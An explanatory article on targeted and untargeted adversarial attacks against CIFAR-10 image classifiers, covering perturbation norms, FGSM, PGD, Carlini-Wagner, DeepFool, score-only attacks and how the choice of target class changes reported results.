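# Targeted and untargeted adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10: choosing and evaluating source and target classes

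## What is the difference between a targeted and an untargeted attack?

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a change, usually very small, made to an image so that the classifier outputs a wrong label. Suppose a neural network correctly labels a photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of small labelled images. An untargeted attack succeeds if the changed photograph gets any other label, such as dog, frog or truck. A targeted attack towards ship succeeds only if the network outputs ship. If it outputs dog, the targeted attack has failed, even though that label is also wrong.

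Cat is here the source class, the true class of the image before the attack, and ship is the target class. The change to the pixels is the perturbation. Write x for the original image, y for its source class, t for the target class, δ for the perturbation and C for the function that maps an image to the network's label. In essentially the notation of *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), the two conditions are:

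- untargeted: C(x + δ) ≠ y
- targeted: C(x + δ) = t, where t ≠ y

In both kinds of attack, δ must also belong to a set of allowed perturbations. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) includes this restriction in its definition. Without it, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a ship.

Every successful targeted attack also counts as a successful untargeted attack, but an untargeted attack can succeed without producing a chosen target class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) therefore describes the untargeted attack as less powerful.

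In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) distinguished four goals: lowering the network's confidence, causing any misclassification, producing some input that receives a chosen label, and pushing an existing input to a chosen label. They called the last goal "source/target misclassification", and it is what most later papers mean by a targeted attack. The third goal also covers images that show no object and so have no source class, such as noise that a network labels as a television.

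### Ten classes, ninety pairs

CIFAR-10 is small enough that a researcher can try every possible target. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it holds 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck, and each has 1,000 test images. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255.

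CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image has nine wrong labels and there are 90 ordered pairs of source and target class. The order matters because making a classifier label a cat as a dog is a different task from making it label a dog as a cat. Attacking all 10,000 test images towards every wrong class takes 90,000 attempts. The standard version of ImageNet, a much larger dataset, has 1,000 classes and therefore 999,000 ordered pairs.

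The CIFAR-10 classes do not overlap, so any label other than an image's own class is wrong. The automobile class includes sedans and SUVs, the truck class includes only big trucks, and neither includes pickup trucks.

### What the network computes and what the attacker knows

For each image, the network computes ten scores called logits, one per class. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, which users read as probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label is the class with the highest logit. For the cat image, an untargeted attack has to raise any one of the other nine logits above the cat logit. An attack targeting ship has to raise the ship logit above all the others, including the dog logit, which may already have been a close second. In practice, attacks optimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for these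 yes-or-no conditions.

An attacker's method depends on their access to the network. In the white-box setting, the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its parameters, and can compute how each logit responds to a change in each colour value. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this knowledge and may only be able to submit images and read the outputs. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, used only the output probabilities to find single pixels whose alteration changed the label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, built an attack without access to a phone app's model and fooled the app with a printed picture of a washing machine.

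Both targeted and untargeted attacks are possible with white-box or black-box access. Researchers mostly test robustness with white-box access, on the old security principle that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that resistance to white-box attacks implies resistance to black-box ones, but the converse is not true.

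### How large a change is allowed

Limiting a perturbation requires measuring its size, which a norm expresses as a single number. Carlini and Wagner describe three norms, with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The L0 norm counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single colour value, regardless of how many values change.

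The choice of norm strongly affects which changes to an image count as small. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74, and turning one black pixel white gives about 1.73. The L2 norms are nearly equal even though the first change is faint and the second is obvious. The L-infinity norms of the two changes are about 0.03 and 1, and their L0 norms, counted in pixels, are 1,024 and 1.

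The perturbation budget, or epsilon, is the largest perturbation the attacker may make. For CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which means the attacker may change every colour value, but none by more than 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested at this level in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Croce and colleagues adopted it for their public leaderboard, alongside a separate leaderboard with an L2 budget of 0.5. The 8/255 budget is still the default in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

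Such budgets are meant to keep a perturbation from changing an image's true label. According to Carlini and colleagues, most CIFAR-10 images become unrecognisable at an L-infinity budget of 0.2, about six times the usual 8/255, and at 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into a plain grey square. Even at 8/255, an attack can sometimes change the true label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people images that a strong attack had produced against their best model. They estimated that the original label no longer fitted roughly 10% of the images, though the human study was small. If an attacked cat really does look like a dog, the label "dog" is poor evidence that the network was fooled.

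An attack can use a budget in two ways. A fixed-budget attack searches for any perturbation within epsilon that meets the condition, and the result is a yes or a no. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest perturbation that meets the condition, and the result is a distance:

- fixed budget: find δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε such that the condition holds
- minimum distance: minimise ‖δ‖ such that the condition holds

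Attacks with and without a fixed budget call for different reporting. An attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed eventually, since it can turn an image of a cat into an image of an actual ship. Its success rate would therefore be uninformative, and Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the mean or median distance instead. The distances for individual images also give the success rate at every budget, whereas a fixed-budget attack normally has to run again for each new epsilon.

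Suppose the smallest perturbation that makes the network classify our cat as a dog has an L2 norm of 0.3, the smallest that produces ship has a norm of 0.6, and the other seven classes need still larger perturbations. The untargeted minimum is 0.3, the smallest of the nine targeted minima. At a budget of 0.5, an ideal untargeted attack succeeds, as does an ideal attack towards dog, but no attack towards ship can. Real attacks search imperfectly, so a failed attempt may mean that no successful perturbation exists within the budget or that the attack missed one. Croce and colleagues therefore treat robust accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly, as an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

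### Adversarial training

Results on CIFAR-10 depend heavily on whether the model has been through adversarial training, which means training on attacked images so that the model learns to resist attack. Mądry and colleagues put it as two nested problems:

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters and L is the loss, which grows as the network gives less probability to the true label. The inner step looks for the perturbation of each training image that raises the loss most, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. The inner step is an untargeted attack because it pushes the network away from the true label without aiming at a particular wrong one. For CIFAR-10, the attack started from a random point within a budget of 8 and took seven steps of size 2. The resulting network classified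 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step attack.

Robustness has improved slowly since then. The RobustBench leaderboard scores models with AutoAttack, a standard sequence of four attacks. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, a normally trained network has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0.0% under attack. The entry for Mądry and colleagues has 87.14% and 44.04%. The top entry as of April 2026, a model by Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images, has 93.68% and 73.71%. Robust models are usually less accurate on clean images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget with normally trained networks of the same or a related architecture, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.59 percentage points lower on average.

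If an untargeted attack at 8/255 succeeds on every image, as it does against the normally trained network, its success rate can't distinguish one undefended network from another. Comparing them then requires smaller budgets, measurements of perturbation distances, or targeted attacks.

### Three outcomes of a targeted attempt

An untargeted attempt either changes the correct label or does not. A targeted attempt has three possible outcomes, and the middle one causes most of the confusion. For the cat and the target ship they are:

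| Label after the attack | As a targeted attempt | As an untargeted attempt |
|---|---|---|
| ship | success | success |
| dog, or another wrong label | failure | success |
| cat | failure | failure |

Su and colleagues call the middle outcome "semi-successful" and leave it out of their targeted success rate. This is correct under the definition above, but a paper has to state that it excludes these cases, because counting every changed label would inflate the targeted rate.

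The two rates also have different denominators. The targeted success rate is a share of attempts, and one image can account for nine of them. The untargeted success rate is a share of images. In one experiment, Su and colleagues took 300 CIFAR-10 test images that the networks classified correctly and attacked each towards all nine wrong classes by changing a single pixel. Against the VGG16 network, 162 of the 2,700 attempts (6.00%) reached their target. The untargeted rate calculated from the same attempts was 30.33%, or 91 images. Against a second network, Network in Network, the targeted rate was lower (4.93%) but the untargeted rate was higher (32.00%), so the two measures ranked the networks in opposite orders. The untargeted gap is only five images and may well be chance, but the rankings can differ, because one network may have a few images that can be pushed into almost any class while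 another has many that can each be pushed into only one.

An evaluation also needs a rule for images that the network misclassifies before any attack. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether the original must be correctly classified. For the leaderboard model of Mądry and colleagues, 55.96% of all test images are misclassified after the attack, but 12.86% were already misclassified before it. The attack succeeded on about 49.5% of the images that the model had classified correctly. Both figures are legitimate, but a reader who doesn't know which one a paper reports can be off by about six points.

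### When the wrong label matters

Often the attacker does not care which incorrect label the model predicts. *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* (2022) defines an attack as untargeted when all incorrect labels are of similar value to the adversary. Papernot and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a driverless car to miss a stop sign. This attacker may not care what the car mistakes the sign for, as long as it does not stop.

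In other cases, only one kind of error is useful to the attacker. A malware writer wants the detector to label a malicious program as benign, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the opposite error, flagging a harmless program as malware, may interest nobody. When there are only two labels, choosing the source class also determines the target, because a malicious file can receive only one wrong label. With more than two labels, an attacker who wants a specific error has to name a target class.

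Kurakin and colleagues cared about the distinction for a different reason, which was how serious the mistake looks. ImageNet contains many closely related classes, so an untargeted attack there can end with one breed of sled dog labelled as another, an error they called uninteresting. By targeting the class the network considered least likely, they obtained more serious mistakes, such as a dog labelled as an airplane. They thought untargeted methods were sufficient for CIFAR-10 because its classes are few and highly distinct.

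That is fair if all that matters is whether the network errs. But some of the ten classes are more alike than others. Six are animals and four are vehicles, so 42 of the 90 ordered pairs of classes stay within one group, like cat to dog or automobile to truck, and 48 cross between groups, like cat to ship. An untargeted success rate counts both kinds of error equally.

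## How are the two kinds of attack computed?

Most white-box attacks of both kinds start from the cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual loss for training a classifier:

J(x, y) = −log p_y

Here p_y is the probability that the network gives to label y for image x. The gradient of the loss, ∇J, has one number for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image. Each number is the rate at which the loss changes as that colour value increases. Training uses the gradient with respect to the network's parameters, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image.

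### One step: the fast gradient sign method

The simplest gradient attack comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It moves every colour value by the whole budget ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give the targeted version alongside it:

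- untargeted: x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))
- targeted: x′ = x − ε · sign(∇J(x, t))

The targeted step differs from the untargeted step in both the label and the sign. For the cat image, the untargeted step raises the loss on "cat", so the network gives cat less probability. The step towards ship lowers the loss on "ship", so ship gains probability. Changing only the label would make ship less probable, and changing only the sign would make cat more probable. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the untargeted step to undoing training. The targeted step is more like training on a cat image with the false label "ship", except that the pixels change instead of the parameters.

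The sign function appears because the method treats the loss as linear near the original image. If no colour value may change by more than ε, a linear loss rises most when every value moves by exactly ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. The rise is then ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. Each value contributes little, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, so the total can be large. In an early test by Goodfellow and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network had an error rate of 87.15% on images altered by the untargeted step, with ε set to 0.1 and the images rescaled so that their values had a standard deviation of about 0.5.

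A single step works much less well in a targeted attack. Even when Carlini and Wagner allowed any ε, a single targeted step reached a randomly chosen class for only 51% of CIFAR-10 images, while many small steps reached it for all of them. The gradient at the original image is accurate only near that image, and the direction that leads to the ship class may change farther away.

The untargeted step has its own weakness, which Kurakin and colleagues called label leaking. They trained ImageNet networks on images attacked with the one-step untargeted method, and the networks then classified such images more accurately than unaltered ones. They attribute this to the formula's simple, predictable use of the true label, which lets the network infer the label from the perturbation. The effect disappeared when they used target-class steps or repeated steps, and they advise against testing robustness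 with a one-step attack computed from the true label.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Repeating the step with a smaller size α gives projected gradient descent, or PGD, the standard fixed-budget attack:

- untargeted: x_(k+1) = Proj[ x_k + α · sign(∇J(x_k, y)) ]
- targeted: x_(k+1) = Proj[ x_k − α · sign(∇J(x_k, t)) ]

Here x_k is the image after k steps, and Proj returns it to the set of allowed images. The untargeted form actually climbs the loss, but the name "descent" has stuck. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, set the procedure out as an algorithm, which runs roughly like this:

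1. Pick a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every colour value by α, up the loss on the true label or down the loss on the target label.
4. Move any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest limit.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the attack succeeds or the steps run out.
6. Restart from a new random point, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds.

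An untargeted run can stop at any wrong label, a targeted run only at its target.

For an L-infinity budget, projection clips each colour value to the allowed range. With a budget of 8, a value that started at 100 must stay between 92 and 108. A value that started at 250 must stay between 242 and 255, because 255 is the highest possible value. For an L2 budget, the attacker usually steps along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

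The number and size of the steps have to fit the budget. In an early version of the attack, without the random start, Kurakin and colleagues used steps of size 1 and a rule that gives ten steps for a budget of 8, which is enough to reach the edge of the allowed range. Mądry and colleagues' training attack takes seven steps of size 2, so it can move a value by up to 14, almost from one edge of that range to the other.

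Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, replaced the fixed step size, which has to be guessed, with a rule that adjusts it during the attack. Their method, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. It halves the step size and resumes from the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss or if the best loss has stalled.

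How much restarts help is less clear. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few images. The final losses clustered tightly with no outliers, which suggests that one run is about as good as another. But *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a case where restarts mattered a good deal. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. An outside evaluator who combined 100 steps with 1,000 restarts got it down to 52.9%, though on a subset of 1,000 images. The findings are compatible, since even a small difference in loss can decide whether a borderline image changes label.

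### A worked example, and how cross-entropy fails

Suppose the network gives our cat image these invented logits: cat 4.0, dog 3.2, ship −1.0, and −2.0 for each of the other seven classes. Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 68% for cat, 30% for dog and 0.5% for ship. Croce and Hein write out the gradient of cross-entropy in terms of the logits z:

∇J(x, y) = −(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i, summed over all i ≠ y

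The untargeted attack climbs this gradient, pushing the cat logit down with weight 0.32 and the nine wrong logits up with weights that sum to 0.32. Dog's weight is 0.305, or 95% of the upward push, so the attack initially moves towards dog even without a target. The targeted attack for ship descends the loss on the label "ship", pushing the ship logit up with weight 0.995, the cat logit down with weight 0.68 and the dog logit down with weight 0.30.

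Multiplying all ten logits by 200 leaves the label of every possible image the same, so the network is exactly as easy to fool as before. But the cat logit is now 800 and the dog logit 640, and dog's probability has fallen below 10⁻⁶⁹. A computer using ordinary 32-bit numbers stores that as zero and cat's probability as exactly 1. Every weight in the untargeted gradient is then zero, so the gradient's sign is also zero and the attack never changes the image. Because of this vanishing gradient problem, a careless evaluator would record the image as robust.

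Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 defence. They ran 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy at a budget of 0.031, after dividing the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. With the original logits, the gradient was zero for almost every colour value and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits alone made the estimate of the model's robustness much more accurate.

Carlini and Wagner saw targeted attacks stall too, on networks trained with defensive distillation. This defence trains a network on another network's softened probabilities and leaves it with logits about 100 times larger than usual. The targeted formula alone does not predict the stall. With t in place of y, the weight on the target is 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 at the start because the network gives cat nearly all the probability. The likely cause is that the software rounds the target's probability to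 zero before taking its logarithm, which loses the useful part of the gradient.

Dividing the logits by 100 before the softmax made an older optimisation attack work again on these networks. The fast gradient sign method still failed, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### The margin loss

An attacker can avoid the softmax altogether by working with the logits. The untargeted margin loss is the highest wrong logit minus the true one:

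margin(x, y) = max over i ≠ y of z_i − z_y

The attack raises this number, and it has succeeded once the number is above zero. For a chosen target, the corresponding gap is the largest non-target logit minus the target logit, which the attack has to bring below zero. At the original cat image, the gaps are:

| Attack | Logits compared | Gap to close |
|---|---|---|
| untargeted | cat 4.0, highest wrong logit (dog) 3.2 | 0.8 |
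| target dog | cat 4.0, dog 3.2 | 0.8 |
| target ship | cat 4.0, ship −1.0 | 5.0 |

The untargeted attack and the attack targeting dog therefore begin with the same step, which raises the dog logit and lowers the cat logit. They can diverge later because the untargeted loss uses whichever wrong logit is highest at each step. If frog overtakes dog, the untargeted attack switches to raising the frog logit.

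In the targeted attack toward ship, the class that ship is compared with can also change. Suppose that halfway through, the logits are cat 2.1, dog 2.6 and ship 1.5. The network now classifies the image as dog, so an untargeted attack would be finished. The targeted attack still has to close a gap of 1.1 between ship and dog, which has replaced cat as the class with the highest logit.

The gradient of the margin loss doesn't contain the network's probabilities, so it doesn't shrink as the network becomes more confident. Croce and Hein compared the losses on 43 models trained to resist L-infinity attacks. With the version of standard PGD that most often did best, average robust accuracy was 54.84% using cross-entropy and 50.42% using the margin loss. Switching to Auto-PGD lowered each figure by only about one point, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step-size rule. But Gowal and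 colleagues found the two losses about equally good on most models. Together, these results suggest that cross-entropy usually works but fails badly on a minority of networks.

Extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle still cause problems with the margin loss, so Croce and Hein also use a version that divides the margin by another difference between logits.

### Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack

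For their minimum-distance attack, Carlini and Wagner replaced the condition that the label must equal t with a penalty f that is at most zero exactly when the network outputs the target:

- minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ)
- f(x′) = max( largest non-target logit − target logit, −κ )

The first term keeps the perturbation small, and the second term falls as the image gets closer to being classified as the target. In an untargeted version, f uses the true class's logit minus the highest wrong logit, which is the untargeted margin with its sign reversed.

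The constant c sets the balance between the terms. If c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the cat image and leaves f unsatisfied. If c is too large, f dominates the optimisation and the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner found that the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. It always worked with c above 1, but the perturbations were larger.

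They therefore use binary search to look for the smallest c that works. If one value of c produces a ship, they try a smaller value next, and if it fails, they try a larger one. When they compared different penalties, they ran 20 rounds of this search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, or 200,000 steps for a single image and target. Even so, none of their attacks took more than a few minutes on an image.

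Logits are also preferable to cross-entropy because the attack needs one fixed c. With cross-entropy, the average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial image, roughly half a million times larger. A value of c large enough to start changing the original image is therefore far too large near the adversarial one.

The optimiser also has to produce a valid image, with every colour value between 0 and 1 on the rescaled range. Clipping after each step can upset optimisers that carry momentum from earlier steps. Clipping inside the formula can leave a value stranded beyond the limit, where the gradient is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead search over a new variable w and define each colour value as

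x_i + δ_i = ½ (tanh(w_i) + 1)

Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the right-hand side lies between 0 and 1. The optimiser can therefore search over all values of w without leaving the set of valid images.

The setting κ controls how far the target class's score must exceed the highest score among the other classes. At κ = 0, the penalty stops falling as soon as the score for ship equals the next highest, so the result sits on the boundary. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that a further slight change can undo such a result. At κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until ship leads by 5. A higher κ requires a larger perturbation but makes the result harder to undo. Carlini and Wagner used high-confidence images to fool a second network that they had not attacked directly.

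The optimiser returns fractions, which must be rounded because an image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. Rounding can push an image that barely crossed the boundary back to "cat". When rounding weakened an attack, Carlini and Wagner repaired the image by changing one colour value at a time to a neighbouring whole number, and this never failed. The problem rarely arises with methods that take coarse steps, such as the fast gradient sign method.

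The same penalty works with other norms, but the L-infinity norm needs an adjustment. It depends only on the largest change, so an optimiser that shrinks the change to one colour value lets another grow, and the two can alternate without progress. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold. Whenever all the changes fall below the threshold, they lower it by 10% and search again.

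### DeepFool: the nearest boundary

The logit gap is a poor guide to distance on its own. What matters is the gap divided by how fast it closes as the pixels change. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built an untargeted minimum-distance attack on this ratio. They treat the network as if it were linear around the current image. The boundary between the true class y and another class k is then flat, and its L2 distance is

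|z_k − z_y| / ‖∇z_k − ∇z_y‖

For the same cat image, if the gradient difference between dog and cat has length 2, the dog boundary is 0.8/2 = 0.4 away. If the difference between ship and cat has length 10, the ship boundary is 5.0/10 = 0.5 away, so DeepFool moves the image towards dog. If the ship difference had length 20 instead, the ship boundary would be only 0.25 away and DeepFool would move the image towards ship, even though an attack using the untargeted margin loss would still start by moving it towards dog.

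A real network is not linear, so the image usually does not land exactly on the boundary. DeepFool recomputes all nine distances from the new point, moves to the boundary that now appears nearest, and repeats until the label changes. It then lengthens the perturbation by 2% to carry the image across the boundary. Because each step is greedy, the result may not be the smallest perturbation that changes the label.

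On a CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues' DeepFool attack found perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 12% for the fast gradient sign method. An older optimisation attack reached 2.4% but took over 50 seconds per image, while DeepFool took 1.1 seconds. Carlini and Wagner's slower method later found perturbations about five times smaller than DeepFool's on their own CIFAR-10 network, so DeepFool's distances may be well above the minimum.

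*Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions* (2020) describes a targeted version of DeepFool that skips the comparison and moves towards the boundary of the chosen class at every step. The ratio can also be used to rank possible targets before an attack begins, as in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024).

### Attacks that see only the scores

An attacker can also work without gradients if the network reveals its output probabilities. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduces a simple method, SimBA, which picks a random direction, such as one colour value of one pixel, and adds a small step. If the probability of the true class falls, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting the step, and if that doesn't help either, it drops the direction and picks another.

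For a targeted attack, SimBA keeps the changes that raise the target class's probability. The rest of the procedure is the same as for an untargeted attack, but targeted attacks need more queries to the network. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the median was 944 queries for untargeted attacks and 7,038 for attacks on a randomly chosen target.

An untargeted attack that lowers the probability of cat does not control which class gains it. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, argue that untargeted score-only attacks waste queries by drifting between classes. They ran SimBA untargeted briefly, then fixed the leading wrong class as the target. Against one standard ImageNet network, this raised the success rate within 10,000 iterations from 43% to 70%. Choosing a random wrong class instead lowered the rate to 14%, so fixing a target helps only if the target is well chosen.

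The same experiments give further evidence for the margin loss, which at every step uses whichever wrong class currently scores highest. Square Attack, a score-only method that changes random square patches, succeeded on 85.0% of images with cross-entropy and 98.7% with the margin loss. Fixing a target early raised the cross-entropy rate to 98.0% but did not improve the margin-loss rate. On adversarially trained networks, Tariolle and Yger found no significant difference between untargeted and targeted runs. They did not test CIFAR-10, and they expect fixing a target early to help less when the attack has fewer classes to switch between.

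## How is the target class chosen, and how much does the choice change the result?

A CIFAR-10 image has nine possible target classes, and the result of a targeted attack depends on which one the experimenter picks. Take the cat image again, and suppose that the smallest perturbations producing each wrong label have these L2 norms: 0.3 for dog, 0.6 for ship, 0.65 for deer and frog, 0.7 for bird and horse, 0.8 for airplane, 0.9 for automobile and 1.0 for truck. Suppose also that the network rates dog the second most likely class and automobile the least likely. The common selection rules then give:

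| Selection rule | Target for the cat | Distance | Runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| easiest of the nine (best case) | dog | 0.3 | 9 |
| random wrong class (average case) | any of the nine | 0.7 on average | 1 |
| hardest of the nine (worst case) | truck | 1.0 | 9 |
| second most likely class | dog | 0.3 | 1 |
| least likely class | automobile | 0.9 | 1 |
| next label in numerical order | deer | 0.65 | 1 |
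| one fixed target for all images | ship, for example | 0.6 | 1 |
| all nine, reported separately | each in turn | 0.3 to 1.0 | 9 |

A paper that reports a distance of 0.3 and a paper that reports 1.0 may therefore be describing the same network.

### Best, average and worst case

Carlini and Wagner defined the first three rules in the table. For the average case, the experimenter picks the target at random from the nine wrong classes. For the other two, the experimenter tries all nine as targets and keeps the easiest for the best case or the hardest for the worst case. "Best" and "worst" are from the attacker's point of view, so the best case is bad for anyone who relies on the network.

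With a minimum-distance attack, the easiest target is the one with the smallest distance. A fixed-budget attack only succeeds or fails on each target, so the best, average and worst cases are defined by counting successes. The best-case rate is the share of images for which at least one of the nine attempts succeeds, and the worst-case rate is the share for which all nine succeed. The average-case rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, which is the ordinary targeted success rate. The best case is relevant to an attacker who will accept any error, and the worst case to one who must be able to produce any label on demand.

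Drawing the target at random takes only one attack per image and gives an unbiased estimate of the mean over the nine targets. However, the results for individual pairs of source and target class are noisy, because a test on 1,000 images spreads 1,000 attempts over 90 pairs, or about 11 per pair. That is enough to estimate an overall mean but not to support a claim about cat to deer. Two experimenters will also draw different targets for the same image unless they share a list. Some datasets supply one. For example, Cai, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*, tested ImageNet classifiers on 1,000 images from a 2017 competition that came with a target label for each image.

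Running all nine targets removes the noise from drawing a target at random, but it takes nine times as long. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) reports that Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack takes 10.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for one target. Attacking all 10,000 test images would therefore take about 29 hours with one target each and nearly 11 days with all nine. DeepFool, which is untargeted, took 0.4 seconds per image, or a little over an hour for the whole test set. Newer hardware shortens all of these times. Running all nine targets also gives the best, average and worst cases, and the result for any fixed target.

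### Picking the target in advance

An experimenter who can't run the attack on all nine target classes can use the network's scores to guess the easiest target (the second most likely class) or the hardest (the least likely class). Either choice needs only one extra pass through the network before the attack.

Cai and colleagues call targets chosen by the network's confidence "easiest" and "hardest", but these are not necessarily the best and worst cases, which are measured after the attack. Confidence is only a prediction of difficulty, and it can be wrong because a class with a larger logit gap can still be nearer, as in the DeepFool example. If distances are exact, the second most likely class can never be nearer than the best case, and the least likely class can never be farther than the worst case, so choosing targets by confidence tends to understate the real spread between easy and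 hard targets. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* ranks targets by logit and gradient together to improve the prediction.

Both rules also make the target depend on the network. If one network rates truck the least likely class for the cat image and another rates airplane the least likely, the attacks on the two networks have different targets. Comparing the results then mixes differences in robustness with differences in targets.

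Kurakin and colleagues introduced the least-likely rule for ImageNet to produce mistakes between dissimilar things. On CIFAR-10 it probably favours pairs of one animal and one vehicle, so it suits a test of whether an attacker can make a model confuse very different classes. It is a poor guide to the mistakes that an untargeted attack would usually cause.

The next-label rule ignores the network altogether. It numbers the classes from 0 to 9 and sets the target to the source label plus one, with 9 wrapping round to 0:

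t = (y + 1) mod 10

One rule is to use the next label as the target. CIFAR-10 numbers its classes alphabetically, so the target is deer for cat images, dog for deer images and frog for dog images. The rule requires no extra computation, and anyone can reproduce it. It also uses each class as a target equally often if the test has the same number of images of each class. Carlini and Wagner used it for a figure of sample attacks, which shows one image of each class.

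The next-label rule covers only 10 of the 90 pairs, and those 10 are not representative. Eight of them (80%) stay among the animals or among the vehicles, compared with 47% of all 90 pairs. The two exceptions are automobile to bird and horse to ship. If a network is easier to push from one animal to another than from an animal to a vehicle, the rule will make targeted attacks look easier than they are on average. It also leaves out cat to dog, dog to cat and automobile to truck, which are among the pairs a reader would most want to see.

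*Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) directly compares the next-label and least-likely rules on CIFAR-10, using attacks against DenseNet, a standard network design. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack succeeded every time under both rules, but the mean distance was 24% larger for the least likely class (0.358) than for the next label (0.288). With the L-infinity version, the largest change to any colour value was 0.014 for the least likely class and 0.012 for the next label. Both results are in the expected order, but the samples were small, with 100 adversarial images per attack.

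The same table lists DeepFool at 0.235, with a 98% success rate. Majumdar and colleagues' figures for DeepFool and for the L2 attack on the next label are identical to those in *Feature Squeezing*, so the two papers don't provide independent measurements.

Using one fixed target for every image fits an attacker with a particular aim, such as making everything look like a ship. The attack runs once per image and skips images of ships, so the CIFAR-10 test set provides 9,000 attempts. The result may not hold for other targets. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, attacked vegetable-seed images towards each class in turn and found that some target classes needed much larger perturbations than others. An experimenter who happened to choose an easy target would underestimate the perturbation size that targeted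 attacks generally need.

### Carlini and Wagner's measurements

The best-known comparison of the three cases on CIFAR-10 dates from 2016. Carlini and Wagner attacked the first 1,000 test images on a small convolutional network with no defence. These are the mean distances, with success rates in brackets, and with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Attack and norm | Best case | Average case | Worst case |
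|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, L0 (pixels) | 5.9 (100%) | 13 (100%) | 24 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0.17 (100%) | 0.33 (100%) | 0.51 (100%) |
| Carlini and Wagner, L-infinity | 0.0092 (100%) | 0.013 (100%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| Fast gradient sign, L-infinity | 0.015 (99%) | 0.029 (51%) | 0.34 (1%) |

In the L2 norm, the perturbation needed to reach a random target was about twice as large as for the easiest target, and for the hardest target it was three times as large. But on the 0 to 255 scale, the three L-infinity means are only about 2, 3 and 5 steps, all below the usual budget of 8. For a strong attack on an undefended network, the choice of target therefore has a large effect on the distance but probably little effect on the success rate at 8/255.

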